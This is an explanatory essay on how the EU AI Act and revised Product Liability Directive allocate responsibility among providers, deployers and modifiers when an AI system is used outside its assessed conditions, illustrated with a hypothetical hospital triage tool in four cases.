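# Who is responsible when an AI system is used outside the conditions it was assessed for

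## What gets certified, and who is in the supply chain

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems normally test and document them for one task, done by trained staff, for one population. Buyers often depart from those conditions. A hospital may use software built for adults on children, or a bank may retrain a product on its own records. If someone then comes to harm, responsibility could fall on the company that built the system, the organisation that used it differently, a firm in between that altered it, or several of them. Two European Union laws are most directly relevant. The AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sets safety duties for those who supply or use AI. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted the same year, governs compensation for people harmed by defective products.

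### What an assessment covers

The common description of an AI model as "certified" is loose under the AI Act, which provides for the assessment of whole systems, not models. In many cases the company that built the system does the assessment alone, and no outside body issues a certificate.

Most AI systems never reach certification. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. Classification depends on the use, so the same technique can be high-risk in a recruitment tool and free of obligations in a music recommender. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission estimated that 85 per cent of systems would face no requirements, a figure that dates from the original proposal.

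An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system qualifies this way if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party check.

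Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers check their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The text of this "internal control" procedure is in *Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

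Biometric systems, the remaining area, sometimes need outside scrutiny. A provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such checks. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must normally use a notified body. These bodies are often private firms, according to de Graaf and Veldt's *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability* (2022). They read the provider's documents, run their own tests and return for periodic audits. De Graaf and Veldt, writing about the 2021 draft of the Act, expected the firms to lack some of the necessary AI expertise at first. Member states have since been slow to set up the assessment framework, and the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus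 on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, list that delay among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Under the amendment's text in EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a system that is both a regulated product and an Annex III use also follows the product law's procedure, which matters for hospital software. If the product law lets manufacturers avoid a third-party check by applying official standards, they can still do so, as long as the standards they apply also cover the AI Act's requirements.

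A CE marking, the label with which a provider indicates conformity, can therefore rest on an independent examination or on the provider's own file. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer can tell the difference. The Commission can extend the use of notified bodies to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and how much capacity the bodies have. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, regardless of who did the first one. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

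General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, receive no certificate under the Act. The definitions of conformity assessment and CE marking in the European Commission's *Article 3* refer only to AI systems. Providers of these models have other duties, mainly to document the model and inform the companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible source of "systemic risk", must also assess and manage that risk. A provider may rely on an approved code of practice to show that it meets these duties, but according to the European Union's recitals to the Omnibus, such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

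Companies also advertise certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An auditor who issues one has examined how an organisation governs its AI work through its policies, assigned roles and risk reviews. The certificate is not evidence that a given model scores patients accurately.

### Models and systems

Under the Act's recitals, a model is a component that becomes a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A language model is a file of trained numbers with a design for computing on them. A chatbot adds a chat window, filters, standing instructions and anything else its provider attaches.

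The boundary between model and system is less clear than the recital implies. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic records. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model", and many of the model definitions described a model only by its relation to a system. For neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the model because it changes the parameters, while a new filter or screen layout changes only the system.

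A court and a company have both relied on the distinction between a model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat over obscene material that it had produced. The court placed the fault with the system's developer, not with the underlying model, because it found that system-level components had elicited the output. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, argued in its defence that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of facial data. Clearview went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that outcome mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case illustrates the argument but does not show that it works.

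### The parties

Besides the provider, the supply chain includes deployers and modifiers. A deployer is an organisation or person, such as a hospital, employer or bank, that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A modifier is a party, such as a fine-tuner, that changes a model or system someone else supplied. The Act's definitions don't include modifiers, and much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility comes from their position between provider and deployer.

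One organisation can hold several roles. A hospital that builds a tool and puts it into service on its own wards is both provider and deployer. A company that builds a model into a product is the provider of the resulting system, whether the model is its own or someone else's. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, points out that the model's provider and the system's provider can therefore be different companies, each with duties. Under certain conditions, a deployer or modifier takes over the provider's duties.

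The chain can be longer than this. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace it from the developer that trains a model, through one or more firms that adapt it, to the user, and finally to the person who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. (They call the adapting firm the "deployer", a word that in the Act means the user.) The developer knows the model's limitations and failure modes but not how others will use it, while the user knows the use but may not know about the failure modes. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting every duty on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They propose leaving primary responsibility with the regulated user while regulation takes more account of how developers and adapters shaped the risk.

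### Three kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can refer to three different legal relationships, and a party may bear one of them without the others.

Regulators enforce public duties. A provider that skips a conformity assessment breaches the AI Act even if nobody is hurt, and an authority can fine it or order the system off the market. National authorities do most of this enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include regulated products such as medical devices. Fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU's general budget, so an injured patient receives nothing from them.

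To get compensation, the victim sues whoever caused the harm, and the court considers the injury and its cause. Under strict liability, the manufacturer, which for AI is usually the provider, must pay for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. Roughly, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under fault-based liability, the usual route against a hospital, the victim must prove careless or wrongful conduct. De Graaf and Veldt distinguish product safety law, whose public duties aim to prevent injury and damage, from product liability law, which compensates for them. They also observed that the draft Act did not harmonise private-law remedies, and the Act as adopted contains no right to damages either.

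Contracts settle which businesses in the chain bear the cost. A supplier can promise a certain level of performance, exclude certain uses, or agree to reimburse the buyer for claims. De Graaf and Veldt advise companies that depend on others for compliance to pass their obligations on "back-to-back", so that each contract mirrors the next. The Act requires a supplier of a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, a breach of that duty can lead to a fine. A contract binds only those who signed it, however, so a clause between a hospital and a software company that moves all risk to the hospital does not by itself defeat a patient's claim against the company.

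### When the rules apply

The rules are taking effect in stages. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the dates for high-risk systems, which had been August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
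|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | New product-liability rules, for products that reach the market after that date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

A provider that has lawfully placed even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Other law still applies in the meantime. Medical-device rules already cover hospital software, and the 1985 product-liability rules still govern products that reached the market before the new rules replaced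 them.

### One tool and four departures

The example throughout is an imaginary triage tool for a hospital emergency department. It takes a patient's age, vital signs and recorded complaint and returns an urgency score, which determines how soon a doctor sees the patient. The provider assessed the tool for adults, with a nurse reviewing every score before it takes effect, and wrote both conditions into the instructions. These conditions are part of the tool's intended purpose, which is the use and circumstances that the provider specifies.

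Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and triage software normally counts as a medical device as well. The tool therefore follows the medical-device procedure, which for most such software involves a notified body. It is less clear when the high-risk requirements start to apply, because the amended Act sets one date for Annex III uses and a later one for regulated products, with no separate date for a system that is both. A cautious provider would prepare for the earlier date, December 2027.

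In case A, the software stays as the provider delivered it. The hospital starts using it on children, whose normal heart and breathing rates differ from those of adults. In another version, the patients are all adults, but the department is short of staff and drops the nurse's review, so the score alone sets the order of the queue. A seriously ill patient gets a low score and waits too long.

Case B still involves adult patients and the nurse, but the hospital begins using the score to decide whom to discharge. The provider designed a low score to mean that a patient can wait, and the hospital now takes it to mean that the patient can go home. One of the patients sent home deteriorates overnight.

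In Case C, the hospital's patients are older than the provider's test population, so its data team fine-tunes the tool on the hospital's own records to improve the scores. The purpose, age limit and nurse's review still match the instructions, but the provider has not assessed the new parameters. An adult then receives a score that is far too low, the nurse accepts it, and at first nobody can say whether the original version would have made the same mistake.

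In case D, the hospital has not bought the triage tool. Staff instead type symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot and follow its advice on who should be seen first, and its advice about one patient is badly wrong. The chatbot company has the duties of a model provider but never offered the product for triage. Neither the company nor the hospital has carried out a conformity assessment for that use.

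## How an assessment fixes the conditions of use

The hospital's conduct in cases A to C is a departure only because it differs from what the provider wrote down before the sale. Under the AI Act, the provider's record is spread across its risk management files, its technical documentation and the instructions that go to the buyer. Together these documents fix the assessed conditions: the purpose, users, affected people, data, settings and human oversight that the assessment covered.

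### Intended purpose

Most of the other entries depend on the intended purpose, which under Article 3, in the European Commission's online text, includes the "specific context and conditions of use". Only what the provider states in the instructions for use, the sales material and public statements, and the technical documentation counts towards that purpose. A brochure that shows the tool sorting children would therefore cast doubt on a manual that limits it to adults.

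Other definitions in the Act depend on the intended purpose. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a tool intended only for adults has not performed badly in the Act's sense if it scores children inaccurately. Misuse means use that does not accord with the intended purpose. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of misuse for leaving open whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines that purpose, but Article 3 names the provider. The handbook's broader criticism, that the Act's definitions of its core concepts create new questions, is fairer for the word "foreseeable", because the Act sets no threshold of likelihood for it.

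### Risk management and foreseeable misuse

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process from development until the system goes out of use. The European Commission's *Article 9* page lists four steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in that use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". It evaluates any further risks found through monitoring after the sale. It then adopts measures against the risks.

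Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. "Misuse" here does not imply bad faith. The European Commission's *Recital 65* refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", considered in the context of the particular system and how people use it. Both versions of case A would probably qualify, because a department that treats adults and children will sooner or later use the tool on a child, and a short-staffed one will be tempted to skip a review step. Case B is more arguable. An urgency score is an obvious shortcut for deciding who can go home, but the provider could argue that discharge is a separate clinical decision that no competent doctor would base on a waiting-room ranking. Case C fits the definition poorly, because the definition concerns the use of a system and the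 hospital's data team altered the system itself.

The article is less clear about what a provider must do about a misuse it has foreseen, but the better reading seems to be that it must act on the risk. Read literally, the fourth step requires measures only against the risks found in the first, which concerns intended use alone, so a provider could conclude that it has to evaluate misuse but need not act on the result. However, paragraph 5 of the same article requires the provider to design out or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps. Under recital 65, providers should also mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse. A recital creates no duties of its own, but it guides the reading of the regulation, and this one supports the duty to act in paragraph 5.

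Article 9 limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. Under Recital 65, dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require "specific additional training for the high-risk AI system", although providers are welcome to consider it. A provider that expects hospitals to use its tool on children would apparently not have to retrain it on children's records. It could instead make the software reject any age under 18, or print a warning.

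Testing also follows the intended purpose. The provider must show that the system performs consistently for that purpose, against metrics and thresholds the provider set beforehand. Article 9 does not require it to test performance under misuse. The article does require providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, but only "in view of its intended purpose", so a provider whose system is intended only for adults can answer that question quickly.

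### The technical file and the instructions

The provider then writes technical documentation, which national authorities and notified bodies use to check compliance, and instructions for use, which go to deployers. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and *Article 13* sets out what the instructions must contain. The table shows where each condition appears, with entries the triage provider might make.

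| Condition | Technical documentation | Instructions for use | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Purpose, version, what the system optimises for | Intended purpose | Ranks waiting patients by urgency |
| Affected people | Assumptions about them; accuracy for particular groups | Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Adults, with separate figures for those over 75 |
| Data | Origin, scope and main features of the training and test data | Input specifications or data-set information, when appropriate | Age, vital signs and complaint, from adult emergency records |
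| Setting | Hardware and other software involved | Circumstances that may affect accuracy | Hospital emergency departments |
| Human oversight | Assessment of the measures needed | The measures themselves | A nurse reviews every score |
| Planned changes | Detailed description and test reports | The changes and their effect on performance | None |

Both documents call for accuracy figures only for the groups the provider intends the system to be used on. The triage provider must therefore give the hospital a figure for older adults, if one is appropriate, but need not give one for children. If use on children is foreseeable and may endanger health, the instructions must mention that danger. The hospital would then know that the tool might be unsafe for a six-year-old, but not how often it makes errors on children.

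The technical file contains far more, including test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An authority investigating an incident can use them to establish what the provider had checked and when. Hospitals do not normally receive this file, even though the definition of intended purpose draws on it. A provider could record a limit in the file and leave it out of the manual, but would then probably breach Article 13, which requires complete, correct and clear instructions that state the intended purpose.

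The European Union's 2026 amendment affects how detailed this record will be in two ways. Small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may complete the technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where equivalent rules in product law can replace the AI Act's requirements for regulated products, including those on risk management and instructions. The amendment allows this only where the overall level of protection does not fall. For the triage tool, medical-device rules might then supply part of the baseline.

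### Why an accuracy figure does not travel

A hospital can follow its instructions exactly and still misread the figures in them. Suppose the triage tool is meant to flag patients who have a dangerous infection, and the provider reports 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. This means that the tool flags 90 per cent of patients who have the infection and correctly leaves 90 per cent of uninfected patients unflagged. A nurse who sees a flag needs a different number, the probability that this patient is infected, which also depends on how common the infection is among the patients arriving at the hospital.

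If *p* is the share of patients who have the infection, the probability that a flag is right is

(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

The table applies this to 1,000 patients in three departments that use the same software with the same error rates.

| Share infected | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right | Infected patients among the unflagged |
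|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 30 of 660 (4.5%) |

Half of the tool's flags are right when 10 per cent of patients have the condition, but only about one in twelve is right when 1 per cent have it. The tool is the same, but there are many more healthy patients for each sick one, so more of its flags are mistakes. A nurse who reviews mostly false alarms may start to accept flags without checking them, which would weaken the oversight that the provider counted on.

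The last column matters more in case B, where the hospital sends patients home on a low score. If the provider measured the tool where 10 per cent of patients were infected, about 1 in 80 unflagged patients had the infection. In a department where 30 per cent are infected, the figure is 1 in 22. A rate of 1 in 22 might be tolerable if patients with low scores only wait longer in the hospital, with doctors nearby, but not if they are sent home.

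This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90 per cent in the new setting, which is optimistic because measured error rates often change too. It also shows a weakness in the rules on what the instructions must contain. Article 13 requires them to state the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A provider that reports sensitivity and specificity could argue that a rarer disease changes neither figure, so there is nothing to disclose. The article also requires, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output and, when appropriate, information about the test data. If the provider states how common the condition was in its test population, the hospital can redo the calculation.

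### Changes planned in advance

An assessment can cover future changes, since a change that the provider planned for at the outset is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4), in the European Commission's text, makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn after the sale, as long as the provider settled the changes at the time of the first assessment and put them in the technical documentation.

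Annex IV requires a detailed description of planned changes to the software and their effect on performance, together with the technical means of keeping the system compliant. A sentence reserving the right to update the software would not be enough. The signed test reports must also cover the changes, and the instructions must list them so that a hospital can find out which version of the tool the assessment covered.

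The triage provider could have used this route for the retraining in case C by specifying which records a hospital may use and what accuracy the new version must reach on a fixed set of test patients before anyone relies on it. A data team that followed such a plan would have had a good argument that it was still working within the original assessment. However, the explicit exemption is for systems that continue to learn, which poorly describes a single round of fine-tuning, so the hospital would have to rely on the general definition. That definition also does not settle whether a provider can plan a change that somebody else carries out. In case C the provider actually planned nothing, so the hospital cannot use this argument.

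### Who draws the line

The provider sets the standard for judging both its own product and its customers' conduct. EU medical-device law, which defines intended purpose similarly, has worked this way for longer, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has had to decide how much weight to give a manufacturer's stated intention. The leading case, *Brain Products* (C-219/11), concerned ActiveTwo, a system made by the Dutch company BioSemi to record electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment, and researchers used it to study cognition. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), the Court held that such a product falls outside the Medical Devices Directive if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose, even if it otherwise fits the definition of a device.

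The Court later applied the same reasoning to software that warns doctors about drug interactions and excessive doses. Such software can be a medical device, but use in a medical setting is not enough. According to Taylor Wessing (2018), the intended purpose, "defined by the manufacturer", must be medical.

However, a manufacturer's description does not always decide whether a product is a medical device. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* explains that the Advocate General in *Brain Products*, who advises the Court before it rules, considered a product that by its nature serves only medical purposes to be a medical device whatever its manufacturer calls it. In July 2026 the Court considered the reverse situation in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), which concerned blank wristbands for identifying hospital patients. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes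 advertising from the manufacturer, Zebra, that linked the wristbands to giving the right drug to the right patient and cited statistics on medical errors. This did not make them medical devices because, according to Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* (2026), a product must also objectively perform one of the medical functions that the law lists. Heuking (2026), another law firm, concludes that manufacturers may keep mentioning patient safety in their advertising.

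These rulings guide interpretation of the AI Act only by analogy. They suggest that a provider's stated purpose will normally stand unless the nature of the product contradicts it, so the triage provider can decide on commercial grounds whether to include children. If it limits the system to adults, it needs test data only on adults, and a hospital that wants to score children must handle any new assessment that requires. If it includes children, it can sell to children's hospitals, but it must collect the data, run the tests and take responsibility for the results. Limiting the system to adults loses sales, because the provider's advertising must respect the same limit.

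Official standards so far do little to limit which metrics and thresholds a provider can use. By October 2026 the Act had one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. Until others follow, providers largely decide for themselves which metrics and thresholds suit the purpose they have chosen, subject to a notified body's view where one takes part.

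### The 2026 draft guidelines

This arrangement is hardest to apply to general-purpose systems, because their providers may state no particular purpose. The chatbot company in case D never offered its product for triage, and it may never have advised against that use either. The European Commission addressed such systems in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In paragraphs 10 to 12, it asks providers to describe the envisaged use unambiguously and explains how it would treat those that do not.

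If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including those uses. The system would then count as high-risk, particularly where its capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A clause in the terms of service forbidding a use would not prevent this if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. The provider has to state its limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all its materials. The Commission would look at contracts, terms of service and usage policies, none of which the definition in Article 3 lists by name.

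Under this approach, the chatbot company could not protect itself by saying nothing about triage. If it sells the chatbot as an assistant for any task, it has not excluded emergency triage, and it would need a conformity assessment. It would probably still need one if it forbids medical use in its terms but shows a nurse at a keyboard on its home page. If its terms, manual and marketing all ruled out triage, it would have a good case that the hospital had used the chatbot outside its intended purpose.

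The Commission's reading has a sound basis in the definition, which counts sales material and statements as evidence of purpose. A provider that advertises a product for everything has indicated its intended use, and a clause that it contradicts elsewhere is weak evidence of what it intends. It is harder to justify treating a failure to exclude a use as an intention to allow it. In *Brain Products*, the Court considered whether the manufacturer intended a medical purpose, and a research device did not acquire one merely because a clinic could have used it.

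The legislators' drafting supports that objection. In the 2026 amendment, they banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and, as a separate ground, systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The legislators explicitly included foreseeable results in this ban, but added no such test when they amended the classification rules in the same regulation.

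The guidelines would not bind a court, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow them. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. No reports of its adoption had appeared by early December, so the wording of paragraph 12 could still change.

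If the paragraph survives, general-purpose providers will have a strong reason to write long, consistent lists of excluded uses. These lists would make the limits easier to find and place more everyday uses of the products outside their intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of Microsoft forbidding customers to screen job applications with its assistant Copilot. An employee who does so anyway could turn the employer into the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might take on that role without realising it.

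## The view that whoever changes the use takes over the provider's duties

Lawmakers and scholars disagree about who should be responsible when someone uses an AI system outside the conditions it was assessed for. Some would hold the party that changed the use responsible, and others the maker that could have foreseen the change. Still others would make each party responsible for its own part, or have one party compensate the victim first and then recover shares from the rest. The AI Act's rules on public duties mostly follow the first view.

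The first argument for this view is that the deployer chooses the context. A hospital that scores children with a tool for adults does so by choice, and it benefits by saving the price of a second system. The provider planned its tests and set its price for adults, and it earns nothing more from the change. The hospital also knows how many children it treats, how many nurses work at night and what became of the patients it sent home, while a provider with customers in several countries may learn none of this. The hospital can therefore at least describe the new use, which someone has to assess.

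Leaving every duty with the original provider would also cause problems. The provider would have to police its customers, or price each sale for the worst use a buyer might make of the product. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, doubts that this is feasible for general-purpose systems that customers reach through an API (a software connection for building a system into other products), because monitoring every downstream use may be impossible. A company could also buy a product that carries no high-risk duties and turn it to a sensitive use. Unless the duties fell on that company, nobody would have them, because the seller never offered a high-risk system.

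Reed and colleagues come close to this view by proposing that the regulated user keep primary responsibility. The AI Act goes further in one respect, because the first provider no longer counts as the provider of the altered system. This releases the first provider from duties under the Act, but liability law determines whether an injured patient can still sue it.

### The deployer's ordinary duties

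Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and suspend it when necessary. A hospital can break these rules and remain a deployer. Both versions of case A depart from the instructions, so both are probably breaches once the high-risk rules apply. The hospital can end the breach by following the instructions again.

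A hospital that has become the provider takes on far more duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 per cent. These estimates concern AI development in general, so they are only a rough guide for a hospital that alters an existing product. The paper also mentions fines under Article 99 of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, but that maximum is for prohibited practices, and a hospital that only skipped an assessment would not face it.

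### Three ways to become the provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three circumstances. The Act's definitions leave out those who modify a system, but the words "other third party" cover them.

| Route | Status of the system beforehand | What the party does | Example |
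|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25(1)(a) | High-risk | Puts its own name or trademark on the system | A hospital group distributes the triage tool under its own logo |
| Article 25(1)(b) | High-risk | Makes a substantial modification, after which the system is still high-risk | A hospital retrains the tool, as in case C |
| Article 25(1)(c) | Not classified as high-risk | Modifies the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk | A company turns a general office assistant into a recruiting tool |

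When a party only rebrands a system, a contract can reallocate the provider's duties, so the hospital group could agree with the software company that the company keeps them. Article 25(1) does not provide for this when a party substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose, so a purchase contract would probably not protect a hospital that had fine-tuned the tool.

Under a separate rule in Article 25(3), the manufacturer of certain regulated products becomes the provider of an AI system used as a safety component if the system reaches the market together with the product under the manufacturer's name. The same applies if someone puts the system into service under that name later. A manufacturer that buys a warning system and builds it into its own branded machine therefore becomes the provider in place of the software firm.

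Whoever gives a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, even without changing it technically. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and uses it to build a tool that filters job applicants by their CVs. The company sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. It becomes the provider because it has given the system a purpose listed in Annex III, even though the underlying system is unchanged.

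### What counts as a substantial modification

For systems that were already high-risk, such as the triage tool, whether a change transfers the provider's duties depends on the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23). It covers changes made after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which it was assessed. The Act treats the modified system as new, so it needs a fresh assessment.

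The concept comes from general EU product law. The European Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022, a notice on how to apply product rules, sets out three criteria, which Schnurr summarises. A modified product counts as a new one if

1. its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen; and
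3. someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

The Blue Guide is not binding, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a similar definition. The AI Act's wording is broader on one point, because the Blue Guide requires a changed hazard or a higher risk, while Article 3(23) of the Act requires only that compliance is "affected" or the purpose modified. Read literally, Article 3(23) could cover a change that makes a system safer.

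Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking outside candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never trained or validated it on, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes to the system's purpose, data and functions are likely to amount to a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them, and the retailer would then be the provider.

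Four variants, each with only one change, are harder to classify.

| Who acts | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| HR department | It uses the system for all advertised jobs, not just entry-level ones | Software, data and the limit to outside candidates |
| HR department | It regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications | Purpose and kind of data |
| HR department | It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu | Code and training data |
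| Vendor | It replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy | Purpose |

The answers depend heavily on what the vendor included in its first assessment. If it assessed the full range of the settings menu, a retailer that moves a slider has made a change the vendor planned for. If it tested only the default settings, the same change may take the retailer outside the assessed conditions, even though no code has changed. Schnurr concludes that providers have a strategic choice, since the breadth of the first assessment determines who has to pay for later ones. In the last variant, the retailer has done nothing, and any new assessment falls to the vendor.

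Case C resembles the second variant, but the argument for a substantial modification is stronger. The retailer retrains on more data of the same kind, whereas the hospital fine-tunes the triage tool because its patients differ from the provider's test population. Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data among the changes that may alter a system's risk profile, and says that retraining can affect compliance if it shifts accuracy between groups of people. The hospital did not intend to make anything worse, but that does not help it under the literal wording, and the provider had planned no changes at all. The hospital has probably become the provider of the retrained tool and should have had it assessed before using it.

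A hospital could also retrain the tool every month without any single round being a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether minor updates have added up to one. He would otherwise keep routine updates outside the rule, so that providers and deployers do not stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the series or contributed to it, and companies that update software constantly would gain from a high threshold. However, Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions, and his concern about discouraging improvements applies equally to a public hospital.

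### A new use without a technical change

In case B, the hospital doesn't change the software but starts using low scores to decide whom to send home. Whether this makes the hospital the provider depends on whether a new use can count as "a change to an AI system".

Schnurr supports a broad reading. He treats a modified purpose as a separate trigger from changes that affect compliance, and assumes that moving a system from one Annex III use to another is a substantial modification. The Blue Guide also lists changes of purpose alongside changes of performance and type. The hazard in case B has changed, since a falsely low score now sends a patient home. An authority that focused on risk would see little reason to treat a new discharge policy differently from a change to the code.

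The wording favours a narrower reading. Article 3(23) refers to a change to the system "as a result of which" the purpose is modified, and in case B no change to the system precedes the new purpose. The legislators made a modified purpose enough on its own only in a separate provision, Article 25(1)(c), which is confined to systems not classified as high-risk. The Act also calls use outside the intended purpose "misuse", and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 distinguish misuse from modifying the purpose. If every use outside the intended purpose modified that purpose, a hospital would become the provider whenever it ignored the manual, and the duty in Article 26 to follow the instructions would have almost no effect.

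The narrower reading seems better, partly because it explains why the legislators treated the two kinds of system differently. Someone who uses an ordinary office assistant has no high-risk instructions to follow, so the legislators needed another way to hold that person responsible when they start using it to rank patients. The hospital with the triage tool already has duties, and it breaches them by using the tool for discharge. The result is still awkward, because a hospital that turned an office assistant into a triage tool would have to assess it as a provider, while one that turned a triage tool into a discharge tool would only be a deployer that had breached its duties.

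The hospital cannot carry on as before under either reading. On the broad reading, it must obtain a new assessment, and the software company is released from the provider's duties. On the narrow reading, the hospital must stop, and the company remains the provider and must still monitor the product after sale.

The same reasoning applies to the children in case A. Their arrival widens the group of people the tool affects, as did the retailer's extension of its screening to all jobs, but the hospital has not altered the tool. The missing nurse is slightly more difficult, because Schnurr includes modified human oversight arrangements in a list of changes that may affect compliance. He offers the list as a basis for guidance, so a change on it is not automatically a substantial modification. Treating a hospital as a software provider because two nurses were off sick would be severe. The argument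 for treating it as one is stronger if it reconfigures the tool so that scores take effect without anyone confirming them, since it has then changed the system as well as the rota.

### What the first provider still owes

Once one of the three routes applies, the original seller is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". In case C, the software company no longer has a provider's duties for the version the hospital retrained, but it remains the provider of the tool in every other hospital.

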